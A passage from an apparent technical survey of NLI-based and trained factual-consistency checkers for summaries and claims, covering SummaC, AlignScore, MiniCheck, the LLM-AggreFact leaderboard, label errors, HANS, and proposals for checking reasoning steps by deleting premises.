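Larger NLI models can also do well without splitting. *TRUE* (2022) compared checkers on 11 collections of summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI, took the whole source as input and had an average ROC-AUC of 81.5%. SummaC-ZS scored 81.4% with an NLI model about 30 times smaller. Size helped the ANLI model, since a smaller version of it scored 76.8%.

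Both methods did worse on sources longer than 200 words, although Laban and colleagues had designed SummaC for long sources. Averaging the two methods' scores with those of a question-based checker raised the result to 86.0%, which suggests that the three often make different mistakes. Of 80 examples that all three checkers appeared to get wrong, 35 had incorrect labels, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

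In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) reached 82.7% on the same benchmark with a model that has only 350 million parameters and processes the whole input once. Their model subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. They also trained it to ignore remarks that need no source, such as "I love american pancakes" in a dialogue. Most of the improvement came from the dialogue datasets.

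The better method depends on the kind of summary. The table gives ROC-AUC on the four collections in *TRUE* that draw on a single news source.

| Collection | Articles from | SummaC-ZS | 11-billion model, whole article | Steen and colleagues, whole article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 81.7% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| QAGS-C | CNN/DailyMail | 80.9% | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 71.3% | 77.9% | 73.5% |
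| QAGS-X | XSum | 78.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

Both whole-article models beat SummaC-ZS on XSum but mostly did worse on CNN/DailyMail. The three checkers use different NLI models, which could explain some of this. However, *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) used one NLI model throughout and found the same pattern. On XSum, checking against whole articles gave a ROC-AUC of 72.8%, compared with 70.3% for SummaC-ZS. On CNN/DailyMail, the scores were 64.4% and 74.5%, respectively.

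That model was trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, so its poor CNN/DailyMail result suggests that training on VitaminC does not by itself solve the length problem. Part of the gap may arise because the experiment split articles that exceeded the model's input limit into chunks and averaged their scores, which lowers the score of a claim that only one chunk supports. CNN/DailyMail articles in the test average 519 tokens and XSum articles 361, so with a typical limit of 512 tokens, averaging would mainly affect CNN/DailyMail.

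### Claims that combine two sentences

XSum summaries probably favour whole-article models because they often combine facts from different parts of the article. Suppose an article contains these two sentences:

- Maria Lopez won the mayoral election on Tuesday.
- The new mayor has promised to freeze bus fares.

The claim is "Maria Lopez has promised to freeze bus fares." The first article sentence doesn't mention fares and the second doesn't name the mayor, so the right label for each is neutral. Together, the two sentences entail the claim, but SummaC-ZS would reject it even with a perfect NLI model, because it compares the claim with only one article sentence at a time.

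Zhang and colleagues estimated from shared words that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the collection, combine more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences didn't fit within a window of five sentences, so giving the model small blocks of neighbouring sentences would often not help.

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem:

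- Schuster, Chen and colleagues took the article sentence with the highest entailment score and the one with the highest contradiction score, and had the model score the claim again against both together. This raised balanced accuracy on XSumFaith from 59.3% to 62.7% but lowered it on FactCC from 89.5% to 86.1%.
- Zhang and colleagues ranked the article sentences by their individual scores and added them to the premise one by one until the probability of "neutral" stopped falling. Their method, InFusE, scored 73.4% on XSum, about three points above SummaC-ZS.
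- *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps the maximum rule but applies it to chunks of five sizes, from the whole document down to a sixteenth of it. At least one chunk will then contain all the evidence, though perhaps with much irrelevant text.

The first two methods still choose sentences by their individual scores, so they may miss a sentence that matters only in combination with another. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that a simple similarity measure ranked evidence spread over several sentences better than NLI models fine-tuned for the task did. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), most checkers improved when they also received the sentences around the best match, but those based on NLI hardly changed.

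A claim can also combine a supported part with an unsupported one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a summary sentence says that Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike, and that the strike could lead to more than 1,000 cancelled flights. The article supports the challenge but not the number. Every article sentence scored low against the full summary sentence. After the researchers split the summary sentence in two, the part about the challenge scored more than four times as high as the part about the flights.

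### Steps with two premises

Combined claims are a minority in most summaries, so a checker can miss many of them and still get a respectable score. They are much harder to avoid in reasoning, because many useful steps draw a conclusion from two or more premises. For example, "Anna has 36 eggs" follows from "Anna has 3 boxes" and "Each box holds 12 eggs" together but from neither alone, so SummaC-ZS should give it a low score. The wrong step "Anna has 24 eggs" should get a similarly low score, so no cut-off could separate the two. SummaC-Conv would have the same difficulty, because both steps would produce nearly the same histogram.

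A score that penalizes only contradictions, like the one in *ROSCOE*, would let both steps pass, because neither premise alone contradicts "Anna has 24 eggs".

Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, measured how much is lost when a model considers premises separately. Each item has four captions of the same photo and one hypothesis. For 1,000 items, annotators labelled the hypothesis against all four captions together and against each caption alone. In 21.8% of these items, none of the four separate labels matched the joint one.

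Lai and colleagues then tried to work out the joint label from the separate ones. A majority vote was right for only 34.6% of items, and a more refined rule for 41.7%. About 42% of the items in their training set are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would probably do about as well as the better rule. The exact figures may not carry over to reasoning, because the annotators accepted hypotheses that were "very probably" true and photo captions differ from premises in an argument. But both rules started from human labels, so a better NLI model would not have corrected their errors.

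The obvious solution is to give the checker all the premises of a step at once. The premises are rarely too long for this. Anna's two premises total nine words, fewer than the average MNLI premise. The model would still have to do the multiplication, but it would have the necessary information.

This requires knowing which earlier sentences are the premises. Twenty earlier sentences form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. A checker could score them all and keep the highest result, but each extra group gives an unsupported step another chance to get a high score by mistake.

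## AlignScore and MiniCheck: checkers trained for documents

The NLI models inside SummaC were trained mostly on premises of a sentence or two. AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) were trained on longer texts and take passages of several hundred words as input, so they can handle claims that combine two nearby sentences, like the one about Maria Lopez and the bus fares.

### AlignScore: one model trained on seven tasks

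Zha, Yang and colleagues built AlignScore by treating many language tasks as the question of whether the information in one text agrees with that in another. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works. Its training data came from seven tasks: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrasing, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Each example became a context, a claim and a label. Depending on the task, the label was a yes or no, one of three NLI-style classes, or a number between 0 and 1.

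Some tasks, such as question answering, needed more conversion. The passage served as the context, and a language model turned the question and its answer into a statement. Many question datasets contain no wrong answers, so another model generated some from the passage with the right answer blanked out. The training data contained 4.7 million examples, with up to 500,000 from each of more than 30 datasets. The checker is a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters.

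To check a summary, AlignScore splits the article into chunks of about 350 words and the summary into sentences. It scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score, and averages these scores across the summary. This is the SummaC-ZS rule with chunks in place of single article sentences. A 600-word article has two chunks, so each summary sentence needs two comparisons instead of about thirty, and each comparison includes neighbouring article sentences.

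Splitting a document into chunks still causes problems when the evidence for a claim falls into different chunks. Godbole and Jia tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read long documents whole. When they made it read documents over 500 words in chunks, it judged claims to be supported 6% less often on average. They also examined claims whose word pairs no longer all occurred in one chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. This problem should rarely affect reasoning steps, because their premises are short.

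### Cleaning and shrinking AlignScore's training data

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi found several faults in the 4.7 million examples. Some of the made-up wrong answers were identical or very close to the right ones, so the data labelled true statements as false. The statements made from questions and answers were often poorly written. Some contexts were longer than the model's input limit, which could cut off the sentence that supported the claim.

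They filtered out the false answers that resembled true ones, joined each question directly to its answer, and dropped the overlong contexts and four unhelpful datasets. They kept only 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, or 452,000 in total. The table gives the average ROC-AUC on three groups of test sets, SummaC, TRUE and SummEdits. SummEdits is a collection of summaries into which a language model inserted errors. DeBERTa is a pretrained model of similar size to RoBERTa.

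| Starting model | Further training data | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (AlignScore) | 4.7 million original examples | 83.2% |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1% |
| DeBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.6% |
| DeBERTa already trained on NLI | None | 82.1% |
| DeBERTa already trained on NLI | 452,000 cleaned examples | 86.0% |
| DeBERTa already trained on NLI | Cleaned examples plus altered names and numbers | 86.4% |

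RoBERTa trained on a cleaned tenth of the data did slightly better than the same model trained on all of it. More of the improvement came from starting with a DeBERTa model already trained on NLI. Before any training on AlignScore's data, that model was only about a point behind AlignScore. Starting from an NLI-trained RoBERTa did not help in the same way (83.8%), so the benefit depends on the model.

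The altered names and numbers in the last row were a response to some odd scores. AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct sentence about mountains with typical elevations of "2,000 ft", but the score fell to 0.02 when Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed the comma. AlignScore also gave 0.97 to a sentence about "Mari Louze" when the source had "Marie Louise", although some readers would excuse that as a misspelling.

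They therefore had a language model change names and numbers in true claims, or write the same number in a different way. After training on such examples, the checker's ROC-AUC on held-out examples rose from 64.0% to 84.8% for names and from 88.0% to 91.8% for numbers. The gain on the three groups of ordinary test sets was only 0.4 points. FactCC had also made large gains on the programmed alterations and small ones elsewhere. The missing comma would matter more in reasoning, where many steps consist largely of numbers.

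### MiniCheck's first generator: facts that need two sentences

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes two weaknesses in existing checkers. They may miss one wrong fact in a sentence that states several facts, and they may fail to combine evidence from different sentences. In one of the paper's examples, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour and accepted weather as an excuse. A checker has to combine the remarks of two speakers to detect that part of the sentence is unsupported.

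To train a checker for such cases, they used language models to write documents for about 400 claims from Wikipedia. One claim was that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The generator works in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, here the number of people and the capacity of the stadium.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the capacity, the sentences were that the stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators and that a renovation had doubled its capacity.
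3. GPT-4 writes a short document that includes all these sentences but does not state the conclusions.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out.
5. The program pairs every document with the full claim and with shorter claims made from some of its facts.

The table shows the labels for four of the documents.

| Left out of the document | Full claim | Over 5,000 people at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 |
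|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| That the capacity doubled | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The original capacity of 1,500 | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The number of people | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Leaving out a sentence doesn't always make a claim unsupported, because the other sentences may still imply the missing fact. Tang, Laban and Durrett therefore had GPT-4 check each shortened document, and they discarded the 53% that still supported the claim. They gave GPT-4 only the missing fact, the remaining sentence of its pair and the other facts, because its judgments are more reliable on short texts than on whole documents.

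### The second generator: sentences removed from real articles

Synthetic documents differ from real ones, so the second generator starts from about 300 news articles. It divides each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. The generator then removes one sentence at a time from each part, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary sentence the remaining text still supports.

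Suppose one part of an article contains the two sentences about Maria Lopez's election and the new mayor's promise, plus a third about the weather on polling day. The summary sentence "Maria Lopez has promised to freeze bus fares" is still supported if the generator removes the weather sentence, but not if it removes either of the others. The generator also pairs each summary sentence with the other two parts of the article, which may give the same information in different words.

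Each generator supplied 7,000 training examples. Tang, Laban and Durrett labelled 40 from each by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the final verdicts 80% of the time for the first generator and 78% for the second, so about one label in five was wrong or at least debatable. The three people's individual labels matched somewhat more often, averaging 85% and 88%.

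### Why deletion teaches a checker to look for all the evidence

The first two Tijuana documents contain nearly the same words, and neither contains the number 3,000. Only the first supports the capacity claim, so a model can't get both labels right by matching words. It has to check whether the document mentions the doubling. VitaminC's contrasting pairs have a similar effect, but they change a fact in the evidence instead of removing it.

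Deletion also avoids a weakness of FactCC's data, in which a model could recognize most altered claims without reading the article. Here the claims are unaltered and appear with both labels. A few clues may remain, since a claim with more facts is more likely to include an unsupported one. Document length is only weakly related to the label. The median is 182 words for supporting documents and 171 for the others in the first generator's data, and 162 and 161 in the second's.

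Tang, Laban and Durrett compared this procedure with simpler prompts. In one, GPT-4 directly wrote documents that did or did not support a claim, and in another, it inserted errors into summary sentences. Models trained on the simpler data did poorly on held-out examples from the two generators, in one case worse than guessing. But a model trained on either generator's data beat all the older checkers in the comparison when tested on the other generator's examples. These tests used only artificial examples, so the results on real claims matter more.

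### LLM-AggreFact and the scores of 2024

For those results, Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that originally combined ten human-labeled datasets and had about 13,000 test claims. Four of the datasets contain summaries of news articles, interviews and council meetings. Five contain statements that language models or AI search engines wrote in answer to questions, and one contains sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite. All the errors are real, and a partly supported claim counts as unsupported.

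One of the ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact, REVEAL, consists of sentences from written-out reasoning, but the benchmark includes only the labels for whether Wikipedia passages support each sentence. A high score is therefore no evidence that a checker can judge whether a step follows from earlier ones.

LLM-AggreFact's main rule is that every checker uses the midpoint of its score range, usually 0.5, as its cut-off. Laban and colleagues had chosen a cut-off for each dataset. A fixed cut-off is closer to practical use, where people often have no labelled examples to tune on. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over the ten datasets in 2024, along with two variations.

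| Checker | Fixed cut-off | Cut-off tuned for each dataset | Fixed cut-off, claims split into facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | – | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 70.4% | 69.1% |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 71.3% | 58.8% |

MiniCheck-FT5, the best of three versions, is a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters. It nearly matched GPT-4's performance, and checking the whole test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

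SummaC-ZS scores higher than SummaC-Conv here, whereas Laban and colleagues reported the opposite. Using one cut-off for all datasets explains the difference, because SummaC-Conv is ahead again when each dataset has its own cut-off. SummaC-Conv learned its weights from FactCC's artificial examples, which are based on CNN/DailyMail. With the single cut-off, it scored 65.2% on CNN/DailyMail summaries, against 51.1% for SummaC-ZS, but was close to guessing on XSum, Wikipedia sentences and single facts from chatbot answers.

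The cut-off also affects how much the generated data appears to help. MiniCheck-FT5 was trained on the 14,000 generated examples and 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same model trained on the ANLI examples alone scored 59.9%. Adding the first generator's data raised this to 71.5%, adding the second's raised it to 72.7%, and adding both raised it to 74.7%. With tuned cut-offs, the ANLI-only model reached 69.1% and the full version 75.1%. So about six points of the 15-point gain came from telling supported and unsupported claims apart more accurately, and the rest came from producing scores better suited to a cut-off of 0.5.

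A comparison with AlignScore supports the smaller estimate. Tang, Laban and Durrett trained AlignScore's model further on the 14,000 generated examples. Its score rose from 70.4% to 72.7% with the fixed cut-off and from 72.2% to 73.7% with tuned cut-offs. The gain is modest, but the new examples equal only 0.3% of the model's earlier training data.

### Splitting claims into single facts

A checker could also avoid overlooking a wrong detail by splitting each claim into its facts (often called atomic facts) and accepting the claim only if it accepts every fact. The last column of the table shows no consistent gain from this. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS improved by about a point, GPT-4 hardly changed, and MiniCheck-FT5 and SummaC-Conv got worse. Splitting also requires two to four times as many checks for most claims, because most contain two to four facts.

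Errors add up when a checker judges each fact separately. If it accepts 95% of supported facts, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a supported claim with four facts only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Splitting should help when the risk of overlooking an error is greater than this loss. This seems true of the CNN/DailyMail claims, which are entire summaries of about three sentences. Splitting them raised GPT-4's score from 66.7% to 70.1% and AlignScore's from 52.4% to 65.6%. On the shorter Wikipedia claims, splitting lowered GPT-4's score from 80.4% to 77.6%. It lowered MiniCheck-FT5's score by four points even on CNN/DailyMail, perhaps because MiniCheck-FT5 was already trained to consider every fact in a claim.

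GauntletScore, a commercial system from 2026, shows a similar trade-off. It splits a claim into parts, asks two or three different models about them and combines the answers by a fixed rule. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that it caught 77.2% of unsupported claims, while one of its models, asked about whole claims, caught 66.6%. But it accepted only 81.9% of supported claims, compared with 89.1% for the single model. On CNN/DailyMail, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the single model caught 21. On the Wikipedia claims, its acceptance rate for supported claims was 17 percentage points lower than the single model's. GauntletScore also uses several models, so splitting the claims may not explain all of these differences.

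Tang, Laban and Durrett also tried having GPT-4 rewrite claims before checking them, so that each claim made sense alone, for example by replacing pronouns with names. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven of the datasets, but no checker's average score rose. This is probably because a claim and its document usually concern the same people and events, so a model can guess what "she" refers to.

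A reasoning step normally states one conclusion, so splitting it should seldom be useful. The exception is a sentence that contains several inferences, such as "Anna has 36 eggs, so she can fill six cartons."

### The standings in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact is now a public leaderboard with an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, as described in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The first leader was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which was trained on examples generated with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-405B instead of GPT-4. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that it scored 77.4%.

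By November 2026, so-called decision models held the top five places. These models answer a question with one of a fixed set of options and a probability, and they write no text. Hobbs and Hinson list the scores as of 15 November:

| System | Company | Average over eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% |
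| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% |

GauntletScore reached 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.5% to 80.5%. All five scores in the table fall within that interval or within a rounding error of it, so the order at the top means little. The scores seem reproducible. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran Jev on the full test set with their own wording of the question and got 78.6%.

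The 2024 averages cover ten datasets and the 2026 averages cover eleven. Without RAGTruth, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, about three points higher than GPT-4's average in 2024. The next table shows the breakdown.

| Dataset | Claims from | GPT-4 (2024) | MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.6% |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries | 76.5% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
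| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 71.4% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Council meeting summaries | 79.9% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia | 80.4% | 72.2% | 87.1% |
| REVEAL | Written-out reasoning | 87.8% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| ClaimVerify | AI search engines | 67.6% | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 79.9% | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 59.2% | 59.0% | 60.4% |
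| LFQA | Long answers | 83.1% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 75.3% | 74.7% | 78.4% |

Two thirds of the improvement over GPT-4 comes from WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA. These checkers were first built to check summaries, but the gains on the four sets of summaries are between one and three points. MiniCheck-FT5 is slightly ahead of the 2026 leader on CNN/DailyMail and interview summaries, but the CNN/DailyMail set has only 57 unsupported summaries, so a difference of two points there could easily be chance.

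Smaller models perform nearly as well. The 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 averages 77.8% over the eleven datasets, and the 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max averages 79.5%. Other recent work trains small checkers to give verdicts that people can inspect. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model to write short reasoning before answering yes or no, and *InFi-Check* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter models to identify finer categories of error.

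Two systems with the same score can make quite different mistakes, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on ExpertQA showed. Godbole and Jia compared which claims the two models flagged as unsupported across the benchmark. On 5 of 14 datasets (they counted RAGTruth as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one model were flagged by both.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found a similar difference between newer systems. They gave 495 claims from the development set of LLM-AggreFact to Jev and to OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error, and GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. The test may underrate GPT-6 Astra,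 which ran at a low-effort setting and did no internal reasoning on most claims. At the high setting it scored 74.1%, though the prompt still called for a one-word answer.

For reasoning, the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts may be the more useful figure, since later steps can build on a wrong step. If a chain contains one bad step, a checker with Jev's rate would accept it about one time in four.

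### Wrong and doubtful labels

Some of the remaining errors on LLM-AggreFact may be due to wrong labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims, most from the benchmark's eleven datasets and the rest from three others. Four language models judged every claim. Two people reviewed each case where a model disagreed with the human label and three other automatic judges approved the model's reasoning.

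That left 344 claims for people to review. The model was wrong in only 68 of them. The label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole sample), and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous cases depended on what the reader knew. In one, the claim mentioned the "Red Devils" and the article mentioned "United", and only a reader who follows football would know that both names refer to Manchester United.

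The corrections changed the ranking of the checkers. Seo and colleagues used macro-F1, another measure that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. Before the corrections, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was second of nine models with 73.4%, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7%. After they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims, o1 rose to 85.4%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rose to 81.2% but fell to fifth. A one-point lead on the leaderboard can therefore depend on which labels are wrong.

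The correction method probably favours large language models somewhat. People reviewed a label only when such a model's verdict differed from it, so wrong labels that matched all four models' verdicts stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 may well be biased in some of the same ways. They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full datasets, because they filtered the claims and balanced the labels first.

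Most of the doubtful labels were on claims marked as unsupported. After the review, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 in the CNN/DailyMail sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. These are two of the datasets on which scores have barely moved since 2024. However, wrong labels can't fully explain the ExpertQA scores. If 21 of every 50 "unsupported" claims were really supported, a perfect checker would still score 79% (the average of 100% and 58%), whereas the best systems score about 60%. The models in Hobbs and Hinson's test also rejected 30% to 40% of ExpertQA's supported claims.

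### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

Seo and colleagues also tested the checkers on harder claims. The claims in Hover combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and those in CoverBench are about complex material such as financial tables. The table shows macro-F1 after the label corrections. The last two rows are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Seo and colleagues trained.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact claims | Hover | CoverBench |
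|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with nine worked examples in the prompt | 85.4% | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 82.0% | 74.9% | 59.3% |
| 8B model trained on ANLI | 80.8% | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| 8B model trained on ANLI and multi-step claims (ClearCheck) | 81.1% | 81.0% | 66.0% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B trailed o1 by about three points on LLM-AggreFact claims, but by more than ten on Hover and almost sixteen on CoverBench. A good score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore a poor guide to how well a small checker handles claims that require several inferences, and reasoning steps often resemble these claims.

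ClearCheck's additional data came from a method much like MiniCheck's. A language model collected a fact from one Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it, answered the question from another article and repeated the process. It then wrote a statement that depended on all the articles. Removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the statement produced unsupported examples. Adding about 25,000 examples of this kind raised ClearCheck's score by more than five points on Hover and more than seven on CoverBench, but barely changed it on ordinary claims. Seo and colleagues also trained ClearCheck to write out its reasoning when asked, but this didn't make its verdicts more accurate.

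### Deleting a premise from a reasoning step

The same idea could supply training data for step checkers. A program would start from a correct solution with known premises for each step, delete one premise and relabel the step. For example, "Anna has 36 eggs" should count as unsupported if either the number of boxes or the number of eggs per box is missing, even though the sentence is true and looks normal. If the program deletes an irrelevant sentence, such as the price of the eggs, the step stays supported.

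This would train a checker on steps that rely on something never stated or derived, a common fault in model-written reasoning. It would also teach the checker to use two premises together, which SummaC cannot do. The examples would contain few signs of alteration for a model to exploit, because the step itself doesn't change.

The program would have to confirm that each deletion matters, since MiniCheck's generator discarded more than half of its shortened documents. Reasoning often repeats itself, so an earlier step may already contain the deleted information. The deleted premise may also be common knowledge. Most readers would accept a calculation without the premise that an hour has 60 minutes, so the designers would have to decide whether such a step still counts as supported.

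Deletion also produces only one type of error, which is missing evidence. A conclusion can be wrong even when all the evidence is present, as with "Anna has 24 eggs" when both premises are there. Neither of MiniCheck's generators is designed to create such cases, although the ANLI examples include contradictions and ClearCheck's changed details are similar. A step checker trained only on deletions would learn to test whether the premises are complete, and it might accept 24 eggs as readily as the correct 36.

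## Tests of how far checkers rely on shared words

Ordinary NLI data contains few examples where word matching gives the wrong answer, unlike VitaminC and MiniCheck's training data. HANS, a 2019 test, showed that models trained on ordinary data behaved as if they were matching words. Later studies tested complete checkers for the same behavior.

### HANS: false hypotheses made from the premise's own words

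McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, first counted how often word matching would succeed on MNLI. They found 2,419 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them, so a model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs is right 89% of the time. In about half of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with another simple rule, without learning to attend to word order.

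HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) consists of 30,000 pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. It targets three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made from the premise's words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken run of the premise's words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
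| Accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program then generated 1,000 pairs from each template by filling in different words. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a model might otherwise reject a sentence like "The book read the student" because it is odd.

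They tested four models trained on MNLI. The table shows accuracy, and guessing would score 50% on each part of HANS.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed pairs | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
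| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT did best, but it got every pair wrong that swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". These results may help explain why ESIM and BERT, which Falke and colleagues had tried as summary checkers, both accepted the claim that Malcolm Fraser's home "was built for inspection".

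HANS is also hard for people, but they make different mistakes. Crowdworkers answered 76% of a sample correctly and did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the models, since other research had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS. Some of this gain probably came from familiarity with the templates. When they left valid passives out of the added data but kept invalid ones, BERT labeled every valid passive as non-entailed, including the inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". The added pairs also helped with comparative sentences from another dataset, where accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose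 from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The HANS sentences are artificial, and all four models are old. But real summarizers make similar errors. Most of the errors that Goyal and Durrett found in CNN/DailyMail summaries were garbled descriptions of events, which often reuse the article's words but relate them to one another incorrectly.

### Checkers compared with a measure of copying

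*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two complete checkers, FactCC and DAE, on real summaries. DAE, by Goyal and Durrett, judges each grammatical link between two words. The paper compared both checkers with density, the average length of the fragments a summary copies from its source. Density measures copying and doesn't otherwise test whether the summary is true to its source.

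The summaries came from 16 systems for CNN/DailyMail, and people had scored their consistency. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human scores but at 0.59 with density. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human scores about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

A checker's scores should correlate somewhat with density, because copied text is usually correct. But the human scores had a correlation with density of roughly 0.4, and a checker that reproduced them exactly would have the same correlation. Both checkers were well above that. Noise in the human scores could account for part of the difference, though it would have to be very large to explain a correlation of 0.76.

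Durmus and colleagues then tested whether each method could tell which of two summarizers was more faithful to its sources. The last column of the table covers only pairs of systems that are good (a human score above 4.5 out of 5) and copy relatively little (a density below 30).

| Method | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
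| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's data, ELECTRA model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, the checkers seem to work well, but so does density alone. Among the better systems, which differ little in density, both checkers did worse than chance. The 16 systems yield only a limited number of such pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

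The last two rows are the best evidence that reliance on copying causes errors. Both models are versions of the pretrained language model ELECTRA, trained on FactCC's artificial examples. In the second version, an added component is trained to predict a summary's density from the model's internal representation, and the model is trained to make this difficult. The second version's correlation with density was only 0.28, and its accuracy on the harder pairs was 59%, more than twice the first version's but still not much better than guessing.

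### Five newer checkers at different levels of overlap

Godbole and Jia looked for the same problem in five newer checkers: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MiniCheck-FT5 and a RoBERTa version of MiniCheck. They divided the claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set into five groups by task, such as summarization or long answers to questions. Within each group, they sorted the claims into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's word pairs that also occur in the source. For each bin, they calculated how many supported claims each checker accepted and how many unsupported ones it rejected.

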